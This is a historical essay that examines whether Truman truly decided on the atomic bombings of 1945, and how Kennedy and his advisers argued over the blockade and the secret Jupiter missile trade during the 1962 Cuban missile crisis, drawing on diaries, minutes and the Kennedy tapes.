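On 16 May Stimson told Truman that he was holding the air force to precision bombing as far as possible, and that similar rules would apply to the atomic bomb (Contrapunk, *Day 34 Book Excerpt American Arsenal*, 2015). He was relying on General Henry Arnold, the commander of the Army Air Forces, who had told him after the Tokyo fire raid of 9–10 March that policy had not changed and that civilian deaths were incidental. Stimson's assurance was wrong about conventional bombing and contradicted the Target Committee's list of cities. But he had not yet obtained that list and may well have believed what he said, and Truman had no obvious reason to doubt him.

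By 1 June Stimson knew better, having read newspaper reports of another raid on Tokyo and asked Arnold for the facts. Arnold explained that Japanese industry consisted of small plants scattered among workers' houses, so destroying it without harming more civilians than in Europe was practically impossible. Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, reproduces Stimson's diary entry for that day and the one on his talk with Truman five days later.

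Stimson brought Truman the committee's advice in that talk of 6 June. He also told the President that the bombing of Japan worried him for two reasons. He did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities", and he was a little afraid that the air force would flatten so much of Japan that the bomb would lack "a fair background to show its strength". Truman "laughed and said he understood". Stimson then ran out of time and left the rest of his agenda for another day.

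It is hard to know what Truman understood. Wellerstein suspects that Truman was simply amused that the air force was doing so well. But Stimson's second worry makes sense only if the background was to be an undamaged city, or at least a built-up area. If Truman followed the remark, he knew in early June roughly what sort of target the bomb needed. Byrnes, who sat on the committee as Truman's representative and had proposed its recommendation, could also have described it to him.

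### The invasion meeting of 18 June

Truman could examine a military plan closely. On 18 June he called in the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Stimson, McCloy and Secretary of the Navy James Forrestal to discuss the invasion of Japan. According to Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House* (1945), he asked whether the Japanese could reinforce Kyushu, the southern island where the first landing was planned, whether a later decision would depend on the Russians, and whether an invasion by white men would unite the Japanese. He asked those present for their opinions and checked that the chiefs were unanimous after considering alternatives. He approved the preparations for Kyushu, with a target date of 1 November, and left the landing near Tokyo for later.

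Truman wanted to know how many casualties to expect, and the answers were vague. Marshall read out a staff paper that gave no total but suggested that casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu should not exceed those on Luzon in the Philippines, where the United States had lost 31,000 killed, wounded and missing. Admiral William Leahy, the President's chief of staff, pointed out that the troops on Okinawa had suffered 35 per cent casualties. Marshall gave the assault force for Kyushu as 766,700 men. At Leahy's rate, that force would suffer about 268,000 casualties, but the minutes do not record anyone making this calculation.

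Seven weeks before Hiroshima, Leahy, a senior adviser, also made the case for softer surrender terms. He feared that insisting on unconditional surrender would only make the Japanese desperate and increase casualties. Truman put the case aside, replying that he had left the door open for Congress to act but did not feel he could change public opinion at that time.

The minutes do not mention the bomb. They record only a brief comment from McCloy, who suggested that the time was right to study every means of bringing out the influence of Japanese who did not favour the war. In later years he told a much fuller story, in which Truman asked for his opinion as the meeting was ending, and he proposed warning Japan about the bomb and letting it keep the Emperor. Historians disagree about how far to trust this story. His account of the surrender terms is plausible, because he had urged the same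 thing on Stimson in May. Nothing in the minutes supports his claim that he proposed a warning about the bomb, although a secretary would have had good reason to leave out so secret a subject. Even in McCloy's version, Truman decided nothing about the bomb that afternoon.

### Kyoto

On 30 May Stimson refused to have Kyoto bombed, and Groves remembered him saying that on this subject he was "the kingpin" and nobody would overrule him. On 1 June Stimson told Arnold not to bomb the city without his permission.

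Groves kept trying to make Kyoto a target. A target sheet of 2 July described the city as a main rail connection between Osaka and Tokyo, with peacetime factories converted to war work and a new plant that might make 400 aircraft engines a month. The project had a map of Kyoto with a mile-and-a-half circle drawn around the aiming point, a railway roundhouse.

Stimson's motives for sparing Kyoto remain uncertain. The Publishers Weekly review of Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* repeats the popular story that Stimson had spent his honeymoon there, but Wellerstein (2023) rejects it in *Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon*. Stimson gave Truman a strategic reason at Potsdam on 24 July. According to his diary, he said that bitterness over bombing the city, a "wanton act", might make it impossible to reconcile the Japanese to the United States rather than to the Russians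 after the war. Truman agreed "with the utmost emphasis".

This is the only decision about using the bomb that Truman is known to have taken part in before Hiroshima. Stimson, his Secretary of War, proposed it, and Truman sided with him against the general running the project, which saved a city of about a million people. Hiroshima had been on the target list since the spring, so Truman was not choosing it as a replacement. Nagasaki was added only at the end.

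### Two accounts of one conversation

Truman wrote in his journal on 25 July that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" rather than at women and children. He wrote that the United States could not drop it "on the old capital or the new", meaning Kyoto or Tokyo. "The target will be a purely military one," he wrote, and the Japanese would receive a warning asking them to surrender, which he was sure they would not do.

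Very little of this matches the plan. Every city on the list had a mainly civilian population, and the Target Committee had ruled out isolated military targets. The warning was the Potsdam Declaration, which did not mention an atomic bomb. The journal also does not match Stimson's diary very well, since Stimson recorded a conversation about Japan's future attitude to Russia and Truman recorded one about sparing women and children.

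### The order and the second bomb

Stimson and Marshall approved the strike order of 25 July. Most historians have assumed that Truman at least saw it, since he was staying near Stimson at Potsdam. In the interview *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history* (Thomas 2026), Wellerstein says he knows of no contemporary evidence that Truman saw the order, and that Stimson and Marshall would not necessarily have thought he wanted or needed to. Groves similarly told a television interviewer in about 1963 that later writers imagined the President must have signed a formal paper naming a place and a date, but "That is not the way it was done."

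The messages from the conference collected in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Use of atomic weapons in the war against Japan* fit this account. There are eleven, all to or from Stimson. He addressed only one to Truman, about the public announcement, on 30 July, after he had returned to Washington. Truman's handwritten reply, which told Stimson to release the announcement when ready but not before 2 August, is sometimes mistaken for an order to drop the bomb.

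The order also covered later bombs, so the timing of the second depended on supply and the weather. Truman had received two schedules, and neither made it obvious that the second attack could come within three days of the first.

| Paper | What it gave as the schedule | Did Truman see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Groves's report, 23 April | First uranium bomb about 1 August, a second by the end of the year; plutonium bombs every ten days from late August | Yes, on 25 April |
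| Harrison's telegram to Stimson, shown to Truman on 24 July | First bomb "of tested type" about 6 August, the next about 24 August, perhaps three in September | Yes |
| Strike order, 25 July | First bomb after about 3 August, others as soon as ready | No contemporary evidence |

The "tested type" was the plutonium bomb that the project had exploded in New Mexico. Harrison left out the uranium bomb, which did not need a test and would be ready at nearly the same time. Truman could have worked out that there would be two bombs in early August, but only by combining the telegram with one page of a long report from three months before. Stimson recorded that Truman was "highly delighted" with the telegram, because he now knew when to issue his warning to Japan. It would have been natural for Truman to read it to mean one bomb in early August and another near the end of the month.

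Truman expected the United States to drop more bombs. According to Messer, he said in his first public statements that the country would keep using the weapon until it had destroyed Japan's capacity to make war. But he probably did not expect the attack on Nagasaki on 9 August. The order did not require anyone to consult him, and there is no sign that anyone told him beforehand.

### The halt of 10 August

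On 10 August Groves reported to Marshall that the next plutonium core was ahead of schedule and the air force could use it on Japan within a week. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the report that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, by then Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked the idea of killing "all those kids".

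Truman's clearest decision about the bomb during the war was that, from 10 August, no further atomic attack would happen unless he ordered it. Under the order of 25 July, the attacks would have continued until somebody stopped them.

Truman's motives for the halt are harder to separate than Wallace's entry suggests. Japan had offered to surrender that same day, which was reason enough to hold back another bomb while the governments exchanged messages. The halt put later attacks under Truman's personal control, but he was still prepared to order one. In a British embassy telegram of 14 August, reproduced by the National Security Archive, he remarks "sadly" that he has no alternative but to order an atomic bomb dropped on Tokyo, a city he had ruled out as a target in his journal three weeks before. Japan's acceptance of the surrender terms arrived a few hours later.

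### Did Truman decide?

On the traditional view, Truman made the decision to use the bomb himself. The U.S. Army's history says he leaned heavily on his advisers but calls the final decision "his and his alone". The historian Wilson Miscamble has defended Truman more recently and, according to Gewen's *Can It Have Been Right?*, thinks he had no viable alternative. Shepherd Express' *Truman and the Bomb* reports that another defender, D. M. Giangreco, argues that Truman knew more about the project before April 1945 than he admitted. But early knowledge of the project would not show much about his understanding of the targets, because nobody had chosen any by then.

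Gar Alperovitz, in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) and later work, agrees that Truman had a choice but thinks he chose badly. He argues that Truman could have ended the war by guaranteeing the Emperor's position or by waiting for the Soviet attack, and that he preferred the bomb partly for its effect on Moscow. Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed* (1975), also thought there were alternatives, although he stressed how much Truman inherited from Roosevelt.

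The best evidence for this side is that some alternatives did reach Truman. Grew raised the Emperor's position with him on 28 May, and Leahy raised the surrender terms at a meeting on 18 June. At that meeting Marshall also read out the chiefs' opinion that Russian entry "may well be the decisive action" that forced Japan to give up, either at that point or shortly after a landing. Truman seems to have agreed. Messer points to Truman's written estimate of when the war would end, in which he expected Japan to be finished once Stalin joined in.

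Statements by American commanders who condemned or doubted the bombing are weaker evidence about Truman's decision. *Was There a Diplomatic Alternative?* collects several, including Admiral William Halsey's 1949 testimony to Congress and a passage from Leahy's memoirs. They show that senior officers had moral or military objections, but most of the statements date from after the bombing, and Truman could not have considered objections he had not heard when he made his choice.

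Barton Bernstein and Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, argue instead that Roosevelt's government built the bomb on the assumption that it would be used, and that Truman inherited this assumption and saw no reason to override it. Groves's sentence about Japan as the expected target supports their view, as does the absence of any meeting on the bomb like the one on Kyushu. Groves described Truman's role as "one of noninterference—basically, a decision not to upset the existing plans". Groves had made those plans and the remark flatters him, but the other records are consistent with it.

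These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Alperovitz mainly asks whether Truman had other options, while Bernstein and Norris ask whether he weighed them. The records suggest that he had some and did not weigh them against the bomb. On 18 June, for example, he approved preparations for an invasion while work on the bomb continued, and the minutes do not show him treating the two as rival plans. Restricted Data takes the middle position that Truman hoped the bomb would end the war but could not know, and that the military was planning both to invade and to drop as many bombs as necessary.

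### Testing Wellerstein's account

Wellerstein goes further than Bernstein and Norris and thinks Truman not only left the plans alone but misunderstood them. His *What You May Not Know About Truman* sets out the sequence he considers more likely than not. Truman thought the choice between Kyoto and Hiroshima was between a city and a military base. He learned the truth on 8 August, when the first damage reports came in, and the Nagasaki attack then surprised him. The halt of 10 August was his first informed decision about the bomb.

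The journal entry of 25 July is the main evidence, and other evidence supports it. Stimson had assured Truman in May that the bomb would follow the rules of precision bombing. A sample announcement that officials gave Truman called the target "Nagasaki Naval Base", and he would not have realised that this was a city. On Restricted Data, Wellerstein also describes five drafts of Truman's radio address of 9 August. In the second, Hiroshima is "purely a military base", which the United States had chosen to spare "women and children and innocent civilians". This wording is close to the journal's. In the speech as delivered, Hiroshima is only "a military base", and the aim was to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible". Wellerstein connects the change with an aerial photograph of the ruined city that Stimson showed Truman on the morning of 8 August.

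The dates of the drafts do not fit this account neatly. The third mentions that the Soviet Union has declared war, so the speechwriters can hardly have finished it before that morning. The fifth borrows from a letter dated 8 August. Both still contain "purely", so the phrase survived several rounds of revision, apparently after Truman had seen the photograph. In the final speech he still spoke of civilian deaths as something that would happen if Japan held out, while American newspapers were reporting enormous casualties. Either the drafts lagged behind what he knew, or they contained what his staff thought the public should hear, so they are not a reliable guide to what he believed on a particular day.

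Truman's letter of 9 August to Senator Richard Russell has a similar problem. He wrote that he regretted the necessity of "wiping out whole populations" and would not do it until it was absolutely necessary. Wellerstein once cited the letter as written before Truman had received a detailed report of the damage, but he later concluded that Truman had seen the photograph on 8 August. Truman may not have taken in what it showed, or he may have been reassuring Russell about future attacks without saying much about the two that had already happened.

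The argument also relies partly on the fact that Stimson's notes of his meetings with Truman never mention telling the President that civilians would die. This omission deserves some weight because Stimson kept a detailed diary and worried about civilian deaths, but it is not evidence about what Byrnes or Marshall may have said. Stimson's diary entry on Kyoto also does not compare the city with Hiroshima, so the contrast that supposedly misled Truman is itself an inference.

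The earlier briefings also complicate Wellerstein's argument. Truman had read or heard in April that one bomb could destroy a city, but he could have known that and still believed the Army would aim it at a base. His June conversation with Stimson is harder to reconcile with the argument, because Stimson brought him advice to hit a plant surrounded by workers' homes and talked about leaving the bomb a "fair background". Truman quite likely imagined a much more military target than Hiroshima was. There is much thinner evidence for the stronger claim that he did not know it was a city and found out in a single morning. The claim about the timing of the second bomb is the best supported, because it fits the schedules he is known to have seen.

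Wellerstein calls his reading of the drafts "highly interpretive", and told Thomas that he tries to mark where he makes an interpretive leap. Reviewers have mostly accepted his interpretation. The book won a prize from the Truman Library Institute in May 2026. The institute's *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (2026) notes that he interprets often-cited documents differently. The reviews quoted on Wellerstein's website, including those from *The Economist* and *Foreign Affairs*, are all favourable, but he selected them himself.

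Two more detailed reviews criticize the book, but not this argument. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* finds the chapters on 1945 to 1950 less deep than the rest. In *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder, a former CIA official, regrets that the book leaves out a well-known article on the hydrogen bomb by the political scientist Warner Schilling, whose theme was how to decide without actually choosing. Lauder thinks the phrase also fits Truman's assent to the targets in 1945. Neither reviewer tests the thesis against the June conversation or the dates of the drafts.

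### The two men between the project and the President

Whether or not Wellerstein is right about Hiroshima, nearly everything Truman is known to have learned about the bomb before its use came from Stimson, or from Groves through Stimson. When the test succeeded, Groves wrote a report for Stimson, who took it to Truman. Details were lost along the way, as Groves did not correct Stimson's talk of war plants, and Stimson gave Truman assurances about precision bombing. A petition from project scientists never reached Truman.

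Twelve people had a say in the committee's advice, but two men largely determined what Truman heard, and one of them did not tell the other everything. Byrnes may have been an exception, since he had attended the committee and could speak to Truman whenever he liked.

It is also hard to find a moment when Truman authorised the attack. On 25 April Groves told him of a plan already in progress. On 6 June he heard the committee's advice and did not object, which is perhaps the closest he came to giving approval. On 24 July he agreed to spare one city. On 25 July others approved the order. He could have refused on any of these occasions, but nobody needed his approval to proceed.

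### How it became one decision

Truman gave a very different account within months. In notes for a speech to journalists in December 1945, he called the use of the bomb "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" and said he had made it at Potsdam. He wrote that he and Stimson had weighed it "most prayerfully", but that the President had to decide. The National Security Archive concludes that he gave himself more responsibility than the record supports. Bernstein has also discussed a later document according to which Truman picked Hiroshima and Nagasaki himself. That cannot be true, since Nagasaki was only the crew's second choice that day.

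The December speech was off the record. The public account came from Stimson's February 1947 article in *Harper's Magazine*, which the Army's history calls the first authoritative explanation. Conant had urged him to answer the critics of the bombing, and McGeorge Bundy, who would later advise Kennedy during the missile crisis, helped him write it. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025), by a friend of Wellerstein, traces the common view of the bombing largely to Stimson's article.

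Stimson could support that view with real events. He described how a committee deliberated, a panel of scientists advised it, and he, as Secretary of War, reached his own conclusion and took it to the President. He then compared the bomb with an invasion that he had been told might cause over a million American casualties, and called the bomb the "least abhorrent choice". Readers could easily conclude that Truman had compared the two and picked one. In the article, Stimson wrote much less about how far the plans had advanced before the committee met, and he could not easily have written that the President might have misunderstood them.

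The casualty figures made the comparison look more decisive than it had been. In December 1945 Truman wrote of saving "a quarter of a million of the flower of our young manhood". The National Security Archive calls this far higher than Marshall's estimate of around 31,000. That is a little unfair to Truman, because Marshall's figure covered only 30 days on one island. Leahy's percentage also points to a total much closer to Truman's, although that total includes the wounded. But the minutes of the 18 June meeting contain no estimate of a million, and nobody there is recorded as suggesting the bomb to the President as a way to avoid the losses.

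## What the secret tapes of October 1962 show

The evidence for October 1962 is much fuller than Arneson's notes of 1945, because Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings. Historians can hear who proposed an option, who objected and how the President replied.

### What Kennedy recorded

In the summer of 1962 Kennedy asked Robert Bouck, a Secret Service agent, to hide microphones in the Cabinet Room and the Oval Office. *Prologue*, the opening of the published transcripts, dates the installation to the weekend of 28–29 July. According to Zelikow and May (2001), in *Preface, The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy*, wires ran from the microphones to tape recorders in the basement, and Kennedy started a recording with a buzzer-like switch at his place at the Cabinet table. By November 1963 he had recorded about 248 hours of meetings and 12 hours of telephone calls.

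Kennedy's secretary, Evelyn Lincoln, knew about the system, as did Bouck and his assistant. Sorensen, one of Kennedy's closest aides, did not, and was astonished to learn of it later. An archivist's history in the Miller Center's *Kennedy Secret White House Recordings* lists Robert Kennedy among the few who knew, but Zelikow and May are certain only that he knew by some point in 1963.

Kennedy never told Bouck why he wanted the recordings. According to the JFK Library's *White House Tape Recordings*, Lincoln said Kennedy wanted them as an accurate record for his memoirs, and because he was angry that several advisers who had supported the failed 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba later claimed to have opposed it.

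Kennedy had to be present to start the recorder, so the tapes have large gaps in the first week. He spent 17 October campaigning in New England, and was in the Midwest from the afternoon of the 19th to the afternoon of the 20th. The historian Mark White has to rely on written notes for the advisers' discussions on 17, 19, 20 and 21 October, so there is no tape of the meeting at which Kennedy chose the blockade. There is also no tape of the small meeting on 27 October that settled the terms for ending the crisis.

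Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, is the source of the usual explanation for President Kennedy's absences, that he wanted his advisers to speak freely. Sheldon Stern, the Kennedy Library's historian from 1977 to 2000, has compared the memoir with the tapes. He finds in *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis* that the President attended every White House meeting while he was in Washington, and kept his campaign engagements so that nobody would suspect a crisis. His advisers may still have spoken more freely without him, but that does not seem to be why he stayed away.

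Voices on the recordings also fade or overlap, and the noise of cups and papers drowns out words, so every transcript is partly an interpretation. The Kennedy family held the tapes until the mid-1970s, and some reels are missing or blank. Zelikow and May think that if anyone tampered with the meeting tapes, it was only by removing some of them. The missing and blank reels for which they give dates come from August 1962 and June 1963, before and after the crisis.

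### 16 October: a strike before the missiles were ready

Fifteen men gathered late in the morning of 16 October to look at the photographs. Stern describes the meeting in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*. Kennedy asked whether the missiles were ready to fire, and Sydney Graybeal, a missile expert, said not yet. His analysts had found no sign of nuclear warheads, but if there were any, the Soviets could mount them in a few hours.

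McNamara argued that any air strike had to come before the missiles became operational, because otherwise the Soviets might launch some of them and cause "chaos" in part of the East Coast. Taylor admitted that a strike would not destroy all of them. Rusk warned that if the Soviets fired any, "we're in a general nuclear war". Together, these points make an air strike look very dangerous, since it would leave some missiles intact and nobody could say when those would be ready. But they also put pressure on the group to act quickly, and the group spent most of the day discussing how large an attack should be. According to White, Kennedy at first believed he would have to order a strike.

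The group spent less time on whether the missiles mattered enough to justify military action. When Bundy asked how much they changed the strategic balance, McNamara answered, "Not at all", and he called the missiles "a domestic, political problem". Kennedy said putting them in Cuba was as though the United States had begun to put missiles in Turkey, which would be dangerous. "Well we did it, Mr. President," Bundy replied. Kennedy also regretted his September warning and said he should have declared then that "we don't care".

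Historians disagree about why Kennedy nevertheless insisted on removing the missiles. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, emphasises domestic politics and American credibility. Zelikow and May think that Kennedy was mainly afraid for West Berlin, which the United States could not defend with conventional forces. If he gave way over Cuba, Khrushchev might try to take the city, and Kennedy would then have to abandon it or use nuclear weapons. The two explanations overlap, because the fear about Berlin was a fear of what Khrushchev would do if he stopped believing American threats. Schwarz adds that Kennedy could have privately offered to exchange the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba before he announced anything. Kennedy made no such offer in the first week.

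At the second meeting, at 6:30 that evening, McNamara suggested a blockade and Ball compared a surprise air strike to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, two ideas that later became important. "This isn't the end. This is the beginning, I think," Ball said of such a strike. Robert Kennedy argued for an invasion. He thought an air strike would achieve too little, because Khrushchev could send more missiles a few months later. He also wondered whether the United States could stage an incident at its Guantánamo naval base in Cuba as a pretext, and mentioned the *Maine*, the American warship whose sinking in Havana harbour had led to war with Spain in 1898.

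### How the blockade gained ground

Several people helped the blockade gain support over the next two days. On 17 October, with the President away, Acheson demanded military action. According to McCone's notes, Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, argued against him and for a blockade.

On the 18th the discussion was on tape again. McNamara often led it, but White regards Thompson as the blockade's main advocate that morning. Thompson thought a blockade would lead to negotiations in which the two governments could defuse the crisis, and he drew Kennedy into a longer discussion of the blockade. His argument was about how the Soviet Union would likely respond, a subject he knew more about than anyone else in the room.

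Ball argued on moral grounds that a country that attacked without warning would be "carrying the mark of Cain" for the rest of its life. Robert Kennedy told his brother that Ball had "a hell of a good point" and that the question was "what kind of a country we are". The United States had spent fifteen years trying to prevent a Soviet first strike, and now it was considering one against a small neighbour. Robert Kennedy still had doubts about the blockade during that meeting, but he told the President separately that he preferred it.

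On 19 October he went further. According to a State Department lawyer's notes, he told the advisers that a sneak attack was not in the country's traditions and would kill thousands of Cubans and many Russians. He wanted a response that showed American determination but left the Soviets room to pull back. Bundy, Acheson and McCone all spoke for an air strike that day, so the advisers were still divided. White thinks the President had also come to favor the blockade by then.

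### The division on 20 October

Kennedy returned to Washington on Saturday, and the National Security Council met from 2:30 to 5:10 that afternoon. The minutes (National Security Council, 1962) list 22 people, including the President, so the group that heard him choose was nearly twice the proverbial dozen. Several were there only to brief him or take notes.

Intelligence officers reported that sixteen missiles were now operational and could be fired about eighteen hours after an order. McNamara had said on Tuesday that any strike must come before the missiles became operational. He now opposed an immediate strike and presented the case for a blockade. Taylor still wanted to attack. He thought that bombing the missiles was less risky than leaving them in place, and that this was the last chance to bomb them before the Soviets hid them.

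The minutes record no vote, but the main positions are fairly clear.

| Position | Who took it | Reasons and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade, then negotiation | McNamara, Stevenson | McNamara expected to have to give up the missiles in Turkey and Italy. Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to offer the withdrawal from Turkey at once, along with the base at Guantánamo |
| Blockade, with a strike only as a possible later step | Rusk, Gilpatric | Rusk wanted to learn first how the Soviets and the allies would react |
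| Blockade, followed by a strike | Robert Kennedy, McCone, Dillon, Thompson | McCone and Dillon would wait 72 hours for the Soviets to respond. Thompson wanted a warning, so that Soviet personnel could leave |
| Immediate air strike | Taylor, Bundy | The Joint Chiefs also favoured this |

Sorensen and Ball also argued for the blockade. Robert Kennedy counted Dillon and McCone as supporters of the air strike "with minor variations", but later in the same meeting McCone opposed starting with a strike. The usual division into a blockade camp and a strike camp therefore obscures how many people wanted both. Only Taylor and Bundy clearly wanted to begin with bombing, but at least four supporters of the blockade expected to bomb within days if it failed.

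McNamara warned that a strike would take 800 sorties and destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles. It would kill several thousand Russians, and he thought it would probably lead to an invasion. The President agreed that the Soviets would respond strongly, perhaps by blockading Berlin. He acknowledged that with a blockade of Cuba, the Soviets might have some fifty missiles ready by mid-December. He chose the blockade anyway, and ordered the military to be ready to bomb the missiles and their sites within three days. Starting with a blockade let him see whether work on the sites stopped before he did anything more violent.

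Kennedy's response to Stevenson's proposal shows that he had already thought about a trade. He sharply refused to give up Guantánamo, but he was willing to discuss the missiles in Turkey later and asked Nitze to study the problems of withdrawing them. The National Security Council minutes end with Kennedy saying that the United States should not open negotiations with such an offer. He objected to the timing, and when Khrushchev proposed a trade a week later, Kennedy was more willing to consider it than most of his advisers were.

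### 27 October: the argument over the Jupiters

On Friday 26 October Kennedy told the ExComm that only an invasion or a trade would get the missiles out of Cuba. That evening he received Khrushchev's letter asking only for a promise not to invade. On Saturday morning an aide handed him a press report that Khrushchev now wanted the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey as well. Turkey owned the fifteen missiles, but the United States had custody of their warheads.

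Stern's *The Trollope Ploy Myth Lives On*, published by History News Network, recounts the day's argument. Most of the advisers wanted to answer the Friday letter and set the new demand aside. Nitze reported that the Turks found a trade "absolutely anathema". Bundy warned that the allies would think the United States was giving up their defence to protect itself, and told Kennedy that everyone in the government who dealt with the alliances agreed. McNamara asked how anyone could negotiate with a man who changed his terms before getting a reply. Thompson objected that a trade of missiles would leave Soviet aircraft and technicians in Cuba.

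Kennedy saw almost at once that the public offer would be hard to refuse. He said the United States would be in an "insupportable position" because to any rational man "it will look like a very fair trade". When Ball called an approach to the Turks unsettling, Kennedy answered, "this is unsettling now George". Americans had tried to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey the year before because they had little military value. Kennedy did not want to bomb and perhaps invade Cuba "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey". The allies might applaud a refusal at first, but he reminded the group "how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow".

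The advisers had some evidence for their view. American diplomats in Paris and Ankara had reported that a trade would do serious damage, and Turkey publicly rejected the idea that day. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department analyst, conceded that the Jupiters were militarily unimportant but pointed out that Berlin was too, and that both mattered as symbols of American commitment. Kennedy did not dispute that a trade would harm the alliance, but he weighed that harm against the harm of a war that might reach Europe. Most of his advisers did this much less. Nobody had talked to the Turkish government about the Jupiters that week.

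The two sides then argued over the wording of the reply. Rusk drafted a passage that put off the Turkish question until after the Cuban crisis, and Kennedy asked whether that amounted to rejecting the morning's proposal. Bundy said it rejected only the immediate connection between Turkey and Cuba. "We're not rejecting the tie-in," Kennedy insisted. He eventually agreed to send a letter based on Friday's terms, but predicted that Khrushchev would "come back on Turkey".

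Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, think that Thompson finally persuaded Kennedy that the Soviets might settle for less. Stern thinks Kennedy was mostly placating his advisers. Kennedy's actions that evening support Stern's view, because he would have had less reason to also offer privately to remove the Jupiter missiles if he had trusted the letter to work.

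News that a U-2 had been shot down over Cuba increased the pressure. The ExComm had prepared for this on 23 October, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*. Eight aircraft stood ready to destroy an anti-aircraft missile site within two hours, and the President would decide promptly whether to send them. McNamara now urged an attack at dawn. Kennedy postponed a response and brought the conversation back to Turkey.

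### Nine people in the Oval Office

When the afternoon meeting ended, President Kennedy invited eight people into the Oval Office: his brother Robert, McNamara, Gilpatric, Rusk, Ball, Bundy, Thompson and Sorensen. Robert was about to see Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and the President wanted advice on what his brother should say.

The group quickly agreed that Robert Kennedy should warn Dobrynin that military action was close and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed their missiles. The President kept pressing for a deal on the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Rusk then suggested that Robert Kennedy tell Dobrynin that the United States would not accept a public exchange, but that the President was prepared to remove the Jupiters once the crisis was over. The others accepted this at once, although most of them had spent the day opposing a trade. Their main objection had been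 the effect on the allies if they learned of one, and Rusk's proposal would keep it secret.

Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin at 7:45 that evening. By his own account, he said that the United States needed a commitment by the next day to remove the bases, and that if the Soviets did not remove them, the Americans would. He called this a statement of fact rather than an ultimatum. He also said the Jupiters would be gone within a short time, but there could be no public deal. His instructions were to add that any Soviet mention of the promise would cancel it. Khrushchev's memoirs give a more dramatic version, in which an exhausted Robert Kennedy warned that the American military might overthrow the President. Welch and Blight find it highly unlikely that he said this.

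Nine of the thirteen people on the ExComm's official list were in the Oval Office and knew of the trade, although Schwarz writes that most members did not. The other four, Johnson, Taylor, Dillon and McCone, were left out, as was Nitze, who regularly attended. Taylor, Dillon and McCone had all been inclined to use force on 20 October, and Nitze had led the resistance to a trade that morning. But Kennedy did not simply choose people who agreed with him, because Bundy had wanted the air strike and most of those in the room had argued against Kennedy that day.

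The full group met again at nine o'clock, and some of its members discussed the next military steps without knowing what the President had just offered. Johnson, who became President thirteen months later, did not know of the offer either. Welch and Blight, citing interviews with Taylor and Nitze from the 1980s, report that neither man was ever told that Robert Kennedy had even met Dobrynin that evening.

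People outside the group received a false account. On 28 October Kennedy telephoned his predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, and said of the Turkish proposal that "we couldn't get into that deal". Eisenhower asked whether the Soviets had set any other conditions, and Kennedy told him there was only the promise not to invade Cuba. McNamara and Rusk later misled Congress, and the administration let journalists portray Stevenson as an appeaser for suggesting a trade. *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, revealed that Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin the Jupiters would soon go, but claimed that the President had already ordered their removal. Participants and newly opened archives made it clear only in the late 1980s that the promise to remove the missiles had been part of the settlement.

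Rusk revealed another secret in a letter of 25 February 1987. He wrote that Kennedy had told him to telephone Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official then at Columbia University, and dictate a statement proposing that both sides remove their missiles. Cordier was to give it to U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, after a further signal from Washington, and U Thant would issue it as his own proposal. Kennedy could then have accepted a public trade that appeared to come from a neutral party. Khrushchev agreed the next morning to withdraw his missiles, so the signal was never sent. As far as Rusk knew, only he, Cordier and the President had known of the plan.

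If Rusk remembered correctly, three people controlled the last alternative to military action. His story fits what Kennedy argued all day on tape, but Rusk is the only source, and he wrote it down 24 years later, when the other two were dead. Even if the story is true, it shows only that Kennedy had prepared a public trade, and he might have hesitated to use it.

### Thirteen Days and the tapes

Robert Kennedy's memoir was long the standard account of these meetings. He drafted it in 1967, and Sorensen completed it after Kennedy's death. Kenneth O'Donnell, an aide who had read an early draft, is said to have told Kennedy, "I thought your brother was president during the missile crisis." Kennedy had used transcripts of the tapes, and almost certainly the tapes themselves, so his errors are hard to blame on bad memory alone.

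In the memoir, Robert Kennedy supports the blockade against those who want to attack, but on the tape of 16 October he wants an invasion. In 1978 his biographer Arthur Schlesinger quoted a remark from that day, preserved in Robert Kennedy's private papers, about how many people an air strike would kill. Schlesinger took it as proof that Robert Kennedy had opposed force from the start. But as Stern explains in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, Robert Kennedy was arguing that bombing was not enough to justify so many deaths and that the United States should invade.

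White's description of Robert Kennedy as a man who wavered is more convincing than Stern's conclusion that he was hawkish from the first day to the last. Stern's view leaves too little room for Robert Kennedy's plea on 19 October against a surprise attack. That day he also supported the blockade, on the 20th he wanted to combine it with an air strike, and on the 25th he suggested bombing the missiles to avoid a clash at sea. The two historians also quote him differently on the first evening. In White's quotation he asks "whether we should just get into it, and get it over with", which could be a man trying out an argument, but in Stern's he makes a recommendation, saying "We should just get into it".

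Robert Kennedy also wrote that in the first five days the group spent more time on the morality of a surprise attack than on any other matter. Stern, citing the tapes, calls this absolutely false. The tapes alone cannot settle it, because they cover only part of those five days and Robert Kennedy made his strongest moral appeal at an unrecorded meeting. But the written minutes of 20 October suggest that Stern is probably right. McNamara said that a surprise attack was contrary to American tradition, and Rusk said that it had no support in law or morality, but these remarks take up only a few lines among pages about missiles, allies and Soviet reactions.

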